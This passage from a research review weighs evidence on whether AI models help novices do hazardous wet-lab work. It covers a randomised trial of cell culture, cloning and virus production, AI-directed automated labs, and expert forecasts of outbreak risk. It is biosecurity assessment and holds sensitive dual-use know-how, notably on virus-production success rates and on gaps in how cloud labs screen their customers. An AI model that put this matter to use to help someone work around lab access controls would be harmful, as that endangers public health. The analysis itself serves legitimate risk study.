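Every interval includes 1, the value indicating that AI made no difference. Cell culture came closest to statistical significance, with a P value of 0.059 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups unequal. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

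The timing of the successes is better evidence that AI helped with cell culture. Half of the AI group had completed the task by day 31, but it took until day 45 for half of the internet group to do so. The AI group was six days faster on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole trial. AI users who succeeded also tended to need fewer attempts.

### Why the main result is weak evidence

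There were only nine successes, so one or two people could have changed the main result. If one more AI user and one fewer internet user had finished, the success rates would have been 6.5% with AI and 5.3% without, and AI would have appeared to help. The confidence interval is also wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The actual rates were far lower, which made the trial much less sensitive. If AI truly doubled a novice's odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If it tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the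 chance was 73%.

The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect. The P value for the main comparison was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The data give no evidence that AI helped people finish, but they can't rule out a benefit large enough to matter for security. They are more informative about large effects, since a rise in the completion rate to 40% would almost certainly have shown up. Many experts had expected AI to help more than it did.

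Cloning and virus production were much harder for novices than the trial's planners had expected. Hong and colleagues' simulations assumed success rates without AI of 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, but the internet group managed only 18% and 12%. They write that novices did much better at cell culture than anticipated, although their simulations had assumed 53%, very close to the actual 55.3%. Of the three tasks, cell culture most obviously depends on clean handling and a practised eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group learned it in eight weeks without one. This fits the estimate by Jia and colleagues that novices can learn to carry out a written procedure in weeks to months.

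### Combining the tasks and counting the steps

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in skill between participants and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, which reduces the influence of a few lucky successes. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. Under the same model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

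For the core tasks together, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. Under the model, the AI group's one-person deficit is mostly due to chance, because that group did better on most of the separate tasks. This is reasonable, but Hong and colleagues used the model only after seeing how few people had succeeded, and five tasks are a small sample for describing a typical task. Some accounts have also misread the 1.4-fold estimate. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, presents it as progress from step to step, but it refers to completing whole tasks.

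The upper limit may be the most useful part of the estimate, because it makes an effect larger than about 2.6-fold unlikely for mid-2025 models, novices and tasks like these. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology exams and computing tasks, models from the same year multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The two trials measured different things, but the comparison suggests much of the benefit seen at a computer did not carry over to finished laboratory work.

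Measures of partial progress favoured the AI group more consistently. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step except the last one in cloning. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also reached the first four, so a group that starts more tasks will tend to stay ahead unless it loses more people along the way. Some early steps were also easy, since participants got credit for saying they had started a task and then for requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In cloning, AI users made their first request sooner than internet users but requested the correct materials at a similar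 rate. AI seems to have helped people get started, which could matter to someone who would otherwise give up, but starting sooner did not help those who chose the wrong materials.

### Who succeeded and what they found helpful

The core-task results suggest that some novices were much better at laboratory work than others. Nobody could begin virus production without passing cell culture, so completing the core tasks meant succeeding at both virus production and cloning. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, but five did in one group and four in the other. These small counts suggest that an average success rate may understate what the most capable novices can do, and a threat assessment has to consider them too.

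Participants who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning, which involved finding patterns in shapes, were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Each additional standard deviation in score was associated with 1.95 times the odds of success in the internet group and 1.84 times in the AI group, though the AI group's result was not statistically significant by itself. There was no sign of a real difference between the groups, and the combined figure of 1.91 was clearly significant. Odds 1.91 times as high correspond to a chance of success of about 70% rather than 55%, which is about as large as the difference associated with access to AI.

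Here a pencil-and-paper type of test predicted a physical skill, as mental tests predict performance at work. This also fits Ackerman's theory that reasoning matters most while a task is new. But only 127 people took the test, and they took it at the end of the trial. They all had ordinary human dexterity already, so the result doesn't suggest that a language model with a high reasoning score would be good at handling cells.

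How much people used AI did not clearly predict whether they succeeded at cell culture. Some hardly used it, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit from heavier use. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because people may ask more questions when the answers are helping or when the experiment keeps failing, and these would push the correlation in opposite directions.

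Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource more often than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may be better than text for teaching clean technique or showing what healthy cells look like. The ranking doesn't mean that AI added nothing for people who already had YouTube, since videos and chatbots can help with different things. Still, as the trial went on, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while internet users became more convinced that it would have helped.

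Some AI users may have missed useful features. Models can examine a photograph of an experiment, but 40% of AI users never uploaded one, even though all participants had received four hours of training in using AI before the trial. However, people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

### Where the cloning attempts went wrong

A common interpretation of the trial was that AI could supply facts but not tacit knowledge. *From Protocol to Pipette*, for example, concluded from this trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues that the mental barriers to dangerous biology were falling faster than the physical ones. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a closer analysis of the cloning task that complicates that interpretation.

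Before doing any laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable method for joining them. They could make both choices at a computer by examining the sequences. Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 people in the AI group requested materials and that 56 of them requested the correct ones. Of those 56, only 12 made both plasmids, so it looked as though the other 44 had prepared properly and then failed in the laboratory.

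In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The table shows what happened to everyone in the AI group, judged by each person's last attempt.

| Outcome on the cloning task | AI users |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
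| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 33 people had chosen the right pieces, and 29 of them had also chosen a method that would work. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 (65%) had a plan that could not have worked regardless of their skill. Under the original coding, 12 of 56 apparently well-prepared people succeeded (21%), compared with 12 of 29 (41%) under the new coding.

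Rodriguez and colleagues also read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also reported that models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The counts in the table don't show how many of the 31 people followed bad advice and how many ignored good advice or never asked. But bad advice on a computational step was clearly common enough to be a serious part of the explanation.

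This weakens the tacit-knowledge interpretation without refuting it. Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, and someone could explain the right choice in a sentence. A text-based adviser should be most useful for this kind of problem, yet the AI group had no advantage in cloning overall. The AI group did best relative to the internet group in cell culture, which depends much more on touch and sight. So the trial does not support a simple rule that AI helps with reasoning but not with hands-on work. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so carrying out the plan was also a substantial obstacle.

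The reanalysis covers only one of the three core tasks. Virus production had a similarly low success rate, and nobody has shown how many of those failures were due to poor advice. The figures also describe only the AI group, so they don't show whether the internet group failed for the same reasons.

#### What correct advice might have achieved

The 41% may overstate the success rate that novices would have reached if the models had given everyone the right plan, because the 29 people who had a workable plan were not chosen at random. They may have been more careful, better at biology or better at questioning a model, and any of these could also have helped them at the bench. If so, the other 31 would have done worse than 41% even with the same plan. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as" 41%, and note that people with the wrong plan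 might have failed for other reasons anyway.

The size of the possible gain depends on p, the chance that one of those 31 people would have succeeded with a workable plan:

successes in cloning = 12 + 31p

If p were zero, the total would stay at 12 of 77, or 16%. If p were 20%, it would rise to about 18 people, or 24%. If p were the full 41%, it would be about 25 people, or 32%. The internet group's actual rate was 18%. The 41% is uncertain because it comes from only 29 people, and by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. It may also be too low for people who had the right plan from the start, because some people may have found the plan too late to correct an ordinary slip.

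#### Good exam scores and bad advice

The organisers had chosen these models partly because they did well on biology benchmarks, including one about cloning. Much of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results therefore arose before anyone had to join any DNA. A benchmark question includes everything the model needs, usually in an expert's words, whereas a novice has to realise that the model needs the DNA sequences, supply them, and notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks written by experts may be a poor measure of how useful a model is to someone who can't do these things.

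The trial is therefore evidence against assuming that a model's exam score shows how much it will help a novice. It is also evidence against assuming that when a novice gets little help, the reason must be that the work is physical. If the reason was partly a digital weakness, a later model with better digital skills might provide much more uplift without being any better at teaching manual technique.

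### What newer models would change

Rodriguez and colleagues also examined models from 2026 to see whether this had already happened. They report that these models no longer make several of the serious mistakes the 2025 models made, including recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method. The newer models also performed much better with poorly written prompts, which matters because novices often don't know how to ask precise questions. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

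The retest is good evidence that one obstacle has become smaller, but it tested only the advice. No novices returned to the laboratory to use it. The 17 people who failed with a workable plan might fail again, because they would still have to carry the plan out. The 2025 trial also supplied a small collection of DNA pieces that included the right ones, which made planning easier than it would be for a cloning experiment designed from the beginning.

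Models do less well on that harder problem. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that leading models could simulate many individual cloning operations but did not reliably combine them into a complete plan that someone could carry out. The models rarely lacked basic knowledge. Their failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required would spot the mistake. A novice may therefore spend days at the bench before finding out that the plan was wrong.

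The two findings are compatible, since a model can answer a narrow question correctly and still make a mistake in a long plan. The remaining errors may also be fairly easy to remove. *BenchBench-Cloning* describes them as errors that an experienced biologist would routinely check for, and an AI agent could run such checks before showing the user its plan. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a specialised biology system that appeared after their trial and makes fewer errors in analysing sequences. A novice who could give such a system the whole computational step would no longer need to know which questions to ask.

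### Other laboratory studies

Before the Active Site results came out, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a similar but much smaller comparison (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). They recruited employees who had never worked in a wet lab and asked them to genetically modify common laboratory bacteria. Some could use an AI reasoning model and others had only the internet. The AI users did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

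With just ten participants, the study could hardly have found a statistically significant difference. If the groups had five people each, and all five AI users succeeded but only two of the others did, the result would still not be significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 8% of the time. The study was a pilot, useful mainly for working out how to run such an experiment. The researchers also recorded how participants dealt with the AI, the equipment and one another, which a success rate doesn't show.

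The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more positive about AI's usefulness to novices. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that novices in AISI's internal studies could succeed at difficult wet-lab tasks when they had access to a language model. Novices who interacted with the model more were also more likely to succeed.

These findings conflict much less with the trial by Hong and colleagues than they seem to. Novices' success with AI is evidence of uplift only if others fail without it, and in the Active Site trial, five people completed all the core tasks with only the internet. AISI reports neither success rates nor comparison-group results for its laboratory work, so its statement is compatible with a large benefit, a small one or none.

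The findings on heavier use are also compatible, because the interval in Hong and colleagues' trial was wide enough to include the positive relationship that AISI reports. In both that trial and AISI's studies, participants chose how much to use the model. Persistent people may both ask more questions and repeat more failed experiments, so persistence could explain the relationship even if the model's answers were useless.

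AISI reports that non-experts who used AI to write a plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Their success rate was less than 4.7 times as high, because an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group's plans had been feasible, for example, 54% of the AI group's would have been, which is 2.7 times the rate.

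Even so, this effect is much larger than anything in the Active Site trial. The obvious explanation is that people can write a feasible plan without being able to carry it out. AISI scored its plan-writing tasks with a marking scheme and had some of the plans tested in a laboratory, which is better than relying on marks alone. But such a test shows only that the plan works for whoever tests it, and a trained scientist may fill gaps or correct small errors that would stop a novice.

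AISI's other results are closer to those of the laboratory trial than its headline findings suggest. It found that models struggled to design complete plasmids, for instance because they put sequences in the wrong order, a mistake similar to those that held back cloning in Hong and colleagues' trial. AISI also found in mid-2025 that models had begun to outperform experts at answering questions about photographs of laboratory problems. Participants in the trial had access to such models at about the same time, but many never sent them a photograph.

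### Trials still missing

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. The newest models available to participants in the trial date from August 2025, and participants could use them only in its last part. Models have since improved greatly at the computational work that went wrong, so the estimate of 1.42 should not be treated as current.

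The trial was slow to prepare but not especially expensive. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and says the work took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. A repeat could be faster now that the tasks and procedures exist, and adding another model for participants to use would cost little.

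A repeat would also need to be more sensitive. It could recruit more people, and giving participants more time might also help, since many were still working on cloning when the eight weeks ended. Testing people with more experience of using AI would show how much of the shortfall arose because novices had not learned to use the models well. METR regards this as one of the main uncertainties, because months of practice or better software built around a model could make the model more useful than it was in the trial.

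In other respects, the trial made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. The organisers provided the laboratory, equipment and materials. The virus was harmless and simpler to make than influenza, and participants did each task separately, without using the product of one in the next. A person planning to cause harm would have to obtain the laboratory, equipment and materials and carry the product of each task into the next, all in secret. But such a person might have more than eight weeks, could study at home, and could pay or persuade someone to help, none of which the trial allowed. The trial's results don't show whether the differences that made the work easier matter more than those that made it harder.

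The largest gap in the evidence is that no published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists, although Anthropic has tested biologists with PhDs on written plans. They might gain less than novices because they already know most of what a model could tell them, or more because they can supply the right details, reject bad suggestions and carry out good ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that experts may benefit when they move into a neighbouring field, where they have the manual skills but lack some of the specialist knowledge.

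Trials with experts would be harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and they would need a task difficult enough for AI to make a difference. Nearly all of them might complete a familiar procedure with or without AI. If the procedure is new, it may be unclear in advance what should count as success. Some of the most relevant tasks would also be too dangerous to set.

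## Laboratories in which AI directs the experiments

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices had to carry out a model's advice themselves. In an AI-directed laboratory, the model proposes an experiment, software turns it into machine instructions, and robots or technicians do the work instead of novices. The results go back to the model, which proposes the next experiment.

The equipment and staff supply the manual skill, so a model that is bad at controlling a robotic gripper might still direct a laboratory very well. The people who set up and maintain the machines also supply much of the tacit knowledge. Digital skill could therefore matter far more in these laboratories than it did for the novices, but a model could cause harm this way only if someone gave it a suitable laboratory.

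### How the loop works

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI and the Boston company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers use over the internet. GPT-5 wrote a plan for a plate of several hundred tiny wells, with a different mixture in each group of four. A program checked that the materials were available and the volumes were possible. Ginkgo's software then converted the plan into machine instructions, and robotic arms and a track moved the plate between instruments. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them and designed the next plates. GPT-5's part took about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

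Other projects divide the work differently. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), scientists did the physical work. At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents both plan the experiments and write the instrument code. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described an early version, and *Nature* published the final paper in November 2026.

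| Project | Goal | Rounds | Reported gain | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Red Queen Bio | Improve a standard cloning method | Five for one step, one for the other | 79 times as many correct clones | All the main bench work |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Make a protein more cheaply | Six | 40% lower cost per gram | Wrote the machine protocols, prepared and improved materials |
| AutoDNA | Build short DNA strands more reliably | Five rounds of changes | Success per added unit up from 93% to about 98% | Built the laboratory, prepared materials, fixed faults |

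### Improving a cloning method

Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, worked with OpenAI on the cloning project. The method has two steps: joining pieces of DNA and getting the result into bacteria that copy it. For the first step, GPT-5 proposed 44 variants in rounds of eight to ten, and scientists reported how many bacterial colonies each produced. For the second, it proposed 13 variants in a single round. OpenAI used fixed prompts so that nobody could steer the model towards an answer.

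The best joining variant improved results 2.6-fold and the best variant of the second step improved them 36-fold, so most of the gain came from the part of the project in which GPT-5 received no results. The five rounds of feedback led to a joining mechanism that OpenAI considers new, though it doesn't expect the mechanism to replace the standard method for most purposes.

The scientists first measured each variant once, and many of the eight best joining variants did less well when retested. Some decline is normal when the best results are chosen from many noisy ones. If 44 variants were equally good and the measurement errors followed a bell curve, the top scorer would appear, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations better than it was. The final figures are more reliable because they come from three independent repeats.

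A robot later tested one of GPT-5's early variants against the standard method. It measured a 2.13-fold improvement, close to the 2.39-fold improvement people had measured, but produced only about a tenth as many colonies as they did. The robot was therefore good enough to compare two methods but much worse than people at making the product. The low yield would matter to someone who needed a certain quantity of a product.

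GPT-5 did much better here than the mostly older models did with cloning in the novice trial, but its task was also quite different. It was improving a method that already worked, whereas the novices needed help to succeed for the first time. OpenAI's scientists also started with the right DNA and had the training to carry out an unfamiliar variant of the method.

### Making a protein more cheaply

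The Ginkgo project was far larger. Over six months and six rounds, GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures for making a protein without living cells. (OpenAI's figure of more than 36,000 covers the whole project.) The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with the previous record of $698 in a recent paper from Michael Jewett's laboratory. Jewett told Scientific American that the new result was "a pretty big deal".

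The 40% saving is a comparison with a published figure, so differences in materials or handling between the laboratories may explain part of it. It also comes from follow-up tests in small tubes, which staff seem to have run by hand. In those tubes, the cheapest mixture tied for the highest yield among the six best mixtures, at 3.04 grams of protein per litre. In the plates that the robots used for most of the project, it had the lowest yield of the six, at 0.29 grams. Smith and colleagues think oxygen probably explains the difference. Even a physical test can therefore give misleading results if the conditions change slightly.

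The results improved sharply in the fourth round. By then, GPT-5 had a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the rival laboratory's paper. Ginkgo's staff had also improved two of the main ingredients. These changes came at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

People did a lot of other work too. After GPT-5's early notes recorded that supposedly identical mixtures were giving very different results, staff reformulated several solutions to make the machines more accurate. They also bought materials that GPT-5 suggested. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the practical details still needed experienced operators.

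Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had serious design flaws. However, the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the automatic check, so the model's error rate was higher than that of the plates that reached the laboratory. Scientific American describes one design that called for a negative amount of water. Technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiment anyway, with a slightly larger total volume.

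The improvement carried over only partly to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues used one of the best mixtures to make 12 others, they detected nine, and only six were plentiful enough to show up in a standard laboratory test.

### What AutoDNA did by itself

AutoDNA's agents search the literature, choose materials, design procedures, write instrument code and schedule the machines. In its longest demonstration, the system stored digital information in 78 DNA strands and read it back correctly. This took 203.5 hours and 11,382 machine operations, according to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet NetEase Tech (网易科技). People mainly cleared away waste and replaced supplies when the system prompted them.

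A run that long needs extremely reliable equipment or someone nearby to fix it. If each operation had an independent 99.99% chance of working, the chance of completing all 11,382 without a failure would be about 32%. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that a few equipment failures required human help. People had also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the materials and interpreted some of the results. Wu and colleagues had described the earlier version as working "without the need of human intervention", which describes its planning better than it describes the laboratory as a whole.

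In another demonstration, AutoDNA improved a method that builds DNA one unit at a time, raising the success rate of each addition from 93% to about 97.8%. The final rate is comparable to the best published results from human experts. A strand is complete only if every addition succeeds, so for strands that need eight additions, the share of complete strands would rise from about 56% (0.93^8) to 84% (0.978^8). The strands in the storage demonstration were only eight units long. At 100 additions, the share of complete strands would still be only about 11%.

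AutoDNA's agents also chose which changes to try, without a list of options from the researchers. They stopped when a shorter reaction time began to reduce the yield. This is good evidence that a model can use physical results to improve a procedure. But all the demonstrations involved DNA or RNA, and none required the system to handle living cells or animals. Turner adds that the *Nature* paper doesn't show whether a novice could use such a system for dangerous work.

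### Programming a laboratory robot

Each of these projects relied on one model or one system, so none can show whether a higher digital score leads to better laboratory results. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on one relevant skill. Its laboratory-automation task required a model to write a program that would make a liquid-handling robot carry out a routine method for joining DNA. The models could test their programs in the robot maker's simulator, and an automatic grader gave partial credit for details such as correct volumes and suitable equipment.

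The models' average scores ranged from 0.51 to 1.00. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got full marks in all ten runs. Nine biologists averaged 0.20. They had PhDs or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming experience, and they had up to five hours to complete the task.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that setting the tasks as coding problems may have understated what the experts could do, and some of the biologists made programming mistakes. A biologist who can't program the robot may still be able to do the same procedure easily by hand, so the result doesn't mean that the models were better at joining DNA.

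The scores also didn't consistently rise with newer models. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, scored 0.93, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.73. With ten runs each, that difference could be due to chance, but a ranking by general ability would probably have put GPT-5.4 higher.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether a model's programs worked on a real robot. They used o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model that was not among the eight. A human assistant told the model where the materials were, ran its programs and sent back any error messages, but did not edit the code. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. These results suggest that the system is reliable but don't prove it, since a system that succeeds only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time.

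The model did worse in simulation than on the real robot. Liu and colleagues suspect that it didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, whereas with the real robot the assistant kept returning error messages until the program ran. So a digital test can understate physical ability if it gives the model less feedback than it would get in use.

### Which digital skills mattered

Coding skill had the most direct connection to physical results. A laboratory robot follows written commands, so a model that can program needs only near transfer to control one. Engineers also arrange these laboratories so that plates and tubes are in the positions the program specifies, which avoids the problems with perception and grasping that held back models in the robot tests.

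Even so, a good coding agent needs a suitable control interface. AutoDNA's coding agent wrote only vague outlines of a program until it had descriptions of the instruments in terms it could use. It then wrote code that ran, and it found and corrected a missing step. AutoDNA's agents could produce these descriptions from instrument manuals, so people may not have to write them for every new machine. *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes a similar system that translates a scientist's goals into the language a robot uses.

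But the Ginkgo project succeeded without this skill, because Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols. GPT-5's main contribution was designing experiments. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and results continued to improve in two later rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the scores identified better experiments. Benchmarks that grade an experimental plan without carrying it out may therefore also fail to identify the better plans.

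It is harder to judge how much the models' ability to interpret results contributed. GPT-5 identified inconsistent measurements, and AutoDNA changed its approach when its yield fell. But a laboratory that tests thousands of mixtures may find a good one even if the model makes little use of each round's results. Controlling the same equipment with ordinary optimisation software would help separate the model's contribution from the benefit of running so many experiments. Neither OpenAI study reports such a comparison.

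### Successes on convenient problems

Published projects are a selected sample, since companies have little reason to announce failed ones. The researchers also chose problems that suited the method. OpenAI picked cloning partly because it had a clear measure of success and each experiment took only a day or two. The protein in the Ginkgo project glows green, so a machine can quickly measure how much of it is present. Many other biological goals have no such signal, so a model working on them could get too little feedback to make progress, or be misled by the feedback it gets.

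Automated laboratories can also produce wrong answers quickly. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight. In 2023 its scientists reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots can't always recover, and the system alerts a graduate student.

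An equipment jam is easy to notice, but *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) warns of silent failures in biology, including contamination and sample mix-ups. A model that sees only the final measurements may mistake the result of such a failure for a real effect and base its next experiments on it.

These weaknesses make the published results an uncertain guide to misuse. A harmful project might have a goal that is much harder to measure, no experienced staff and no working method to start from. But the published projects used GPT-5 and other models that are now well behind the best available. Better models could make fewer design errors, though they would still depend on the equipment and the people who fix it.

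### Who can use these laboratories

Researchers can now use an automated laboratory without owning one. Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers on 2 March 2026, with prices starting at $39 per run. A customer submits an experiment, receives a cost estimate and can then have the experiment run remotely. At a demonstration in February, visitors typed their requests in ordinary language.

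Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, looks forward to a time when "everyday people can ask scientific questions". In Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy is enthusiastic about AI in research but warns that it could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable goals.

There is little public information on how operators check their customers. Scientific American's accounts of Ginkgo's service cover its prices and ordering process but not whether staff verify customers' identities or review the purpose of their experiments. Ginkgo may well do both, but without those details it is impossible to say how hard it would be for someone with harmful intentions to use the service.

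In the technical papers, Ginkgo's software checks whether an experiment is physically possible, and AutoDNA's simulator looks for mistakes such as measuring a sample before it is in the instrument. A dangerous experiment could pass both checks. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou of Stanford also distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity, and recommends screening experiments before they run. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, has said that the laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, with human authorisation and a way to pause experiments in progress. R&D World's *The self driving lab* reports on a framework for automated biology that would require human checkpoints between all stages of the work.

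Turner also wants access controls, records of who authorised each experiment, and tests of what users can do with a complete system, including its safeguards. A model that is harmless when a laboratory reviews every order could be dangerous without that review. Turner cites RAND's 2026 research on AI agents that use biological tools, which is relevant to turning digital designs into physical DNA.

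Someone who wanted to avoid an operator's checks would need a private laboratory, and would again face many of the practical barriers. The automated set-up for studying gut microbes at the Innovative Genomics Institute in California cost $1 million and still needs an automation engineer and a microbiologist to run it.

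## Forecasts, expert opinion and public opinion

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe the way researchers can count how many novices manage to grow cells or how often a robot stacks a bowl. Estimates of that chance depend on judgement about everything the experiments leave out, including how many people would try to cause a catastrophe. One way to check such judgement is to ask people to predict an experiment's result in advance.

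### Predicting the laboratory trial

Before the results of Active Site's trial of AI-assisted novices came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

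| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts suggest that people expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists were furthest off, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the superforecasters. The virologists' main mistake seems to have been overestimating novices rather than AI. Their median forecasts were only ten percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with eight for the superforecasters, but they expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with the internet alone. After years of doing this work, they may have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

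The differences between the groups are statistically weak. The clearest was between the virologists' and everyone else's forecasts of the AI group's success rate (40% versus 20%, P = 0.065). The superforecasters' lead over the two expert groups combined had P values of 0.24 with AI and 0.73 without it. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups came out in the same order in more than 75% of the samples. This is moderate evidence that forecasting skill helped more than knowledge of virology, but it comes from a single trial.

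### How the result changed estimates of risk

The forecasters also estimated the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents as well as attacks, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues report that 26 of the 65 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although they write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly. The forecasters cut their estimates of how many novices could make a virus from start to finish much more sharply. They apparently accepted the evidence about laboratory skill but thought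 that most of the outbreak risk depended on other things.

Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasters would respond to a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, a fivefold uplift, the median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Both answers fit a simple formula:

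risk = 0.3% × (1 − s + s · u)

Here u is the factor by which novices' success increases, and s is the share of today's risk that increases with it. A risk of 0.7% at u = 5 gives an s of about 33%, and a risk of 1.3% at u = 10 gives about 37%. These values would be consistent with a typical forecaster thinking that roughly a third of the risk depended on how many novices could do the work, and the rest on things like accidents and skilled attackers. This interpretation is rough, because the medians of many people's answers need not follow any one person's reasoning.

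The range of risk estimates was much narrower in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the forecasters having seen both the trial's result and one another's predictions. The forecasters saw these together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The trial's result gave them evidence, but people may also move towards a group's average just because they have seen it, so the narrower range doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate.

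After seeing the result, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than succeeded in 2025. These forecasts may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had ruined many cloning attempts, and forecasters had already badly underestimated how quickly models would improve at biology exams.

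### When a model passed the virologists' exam

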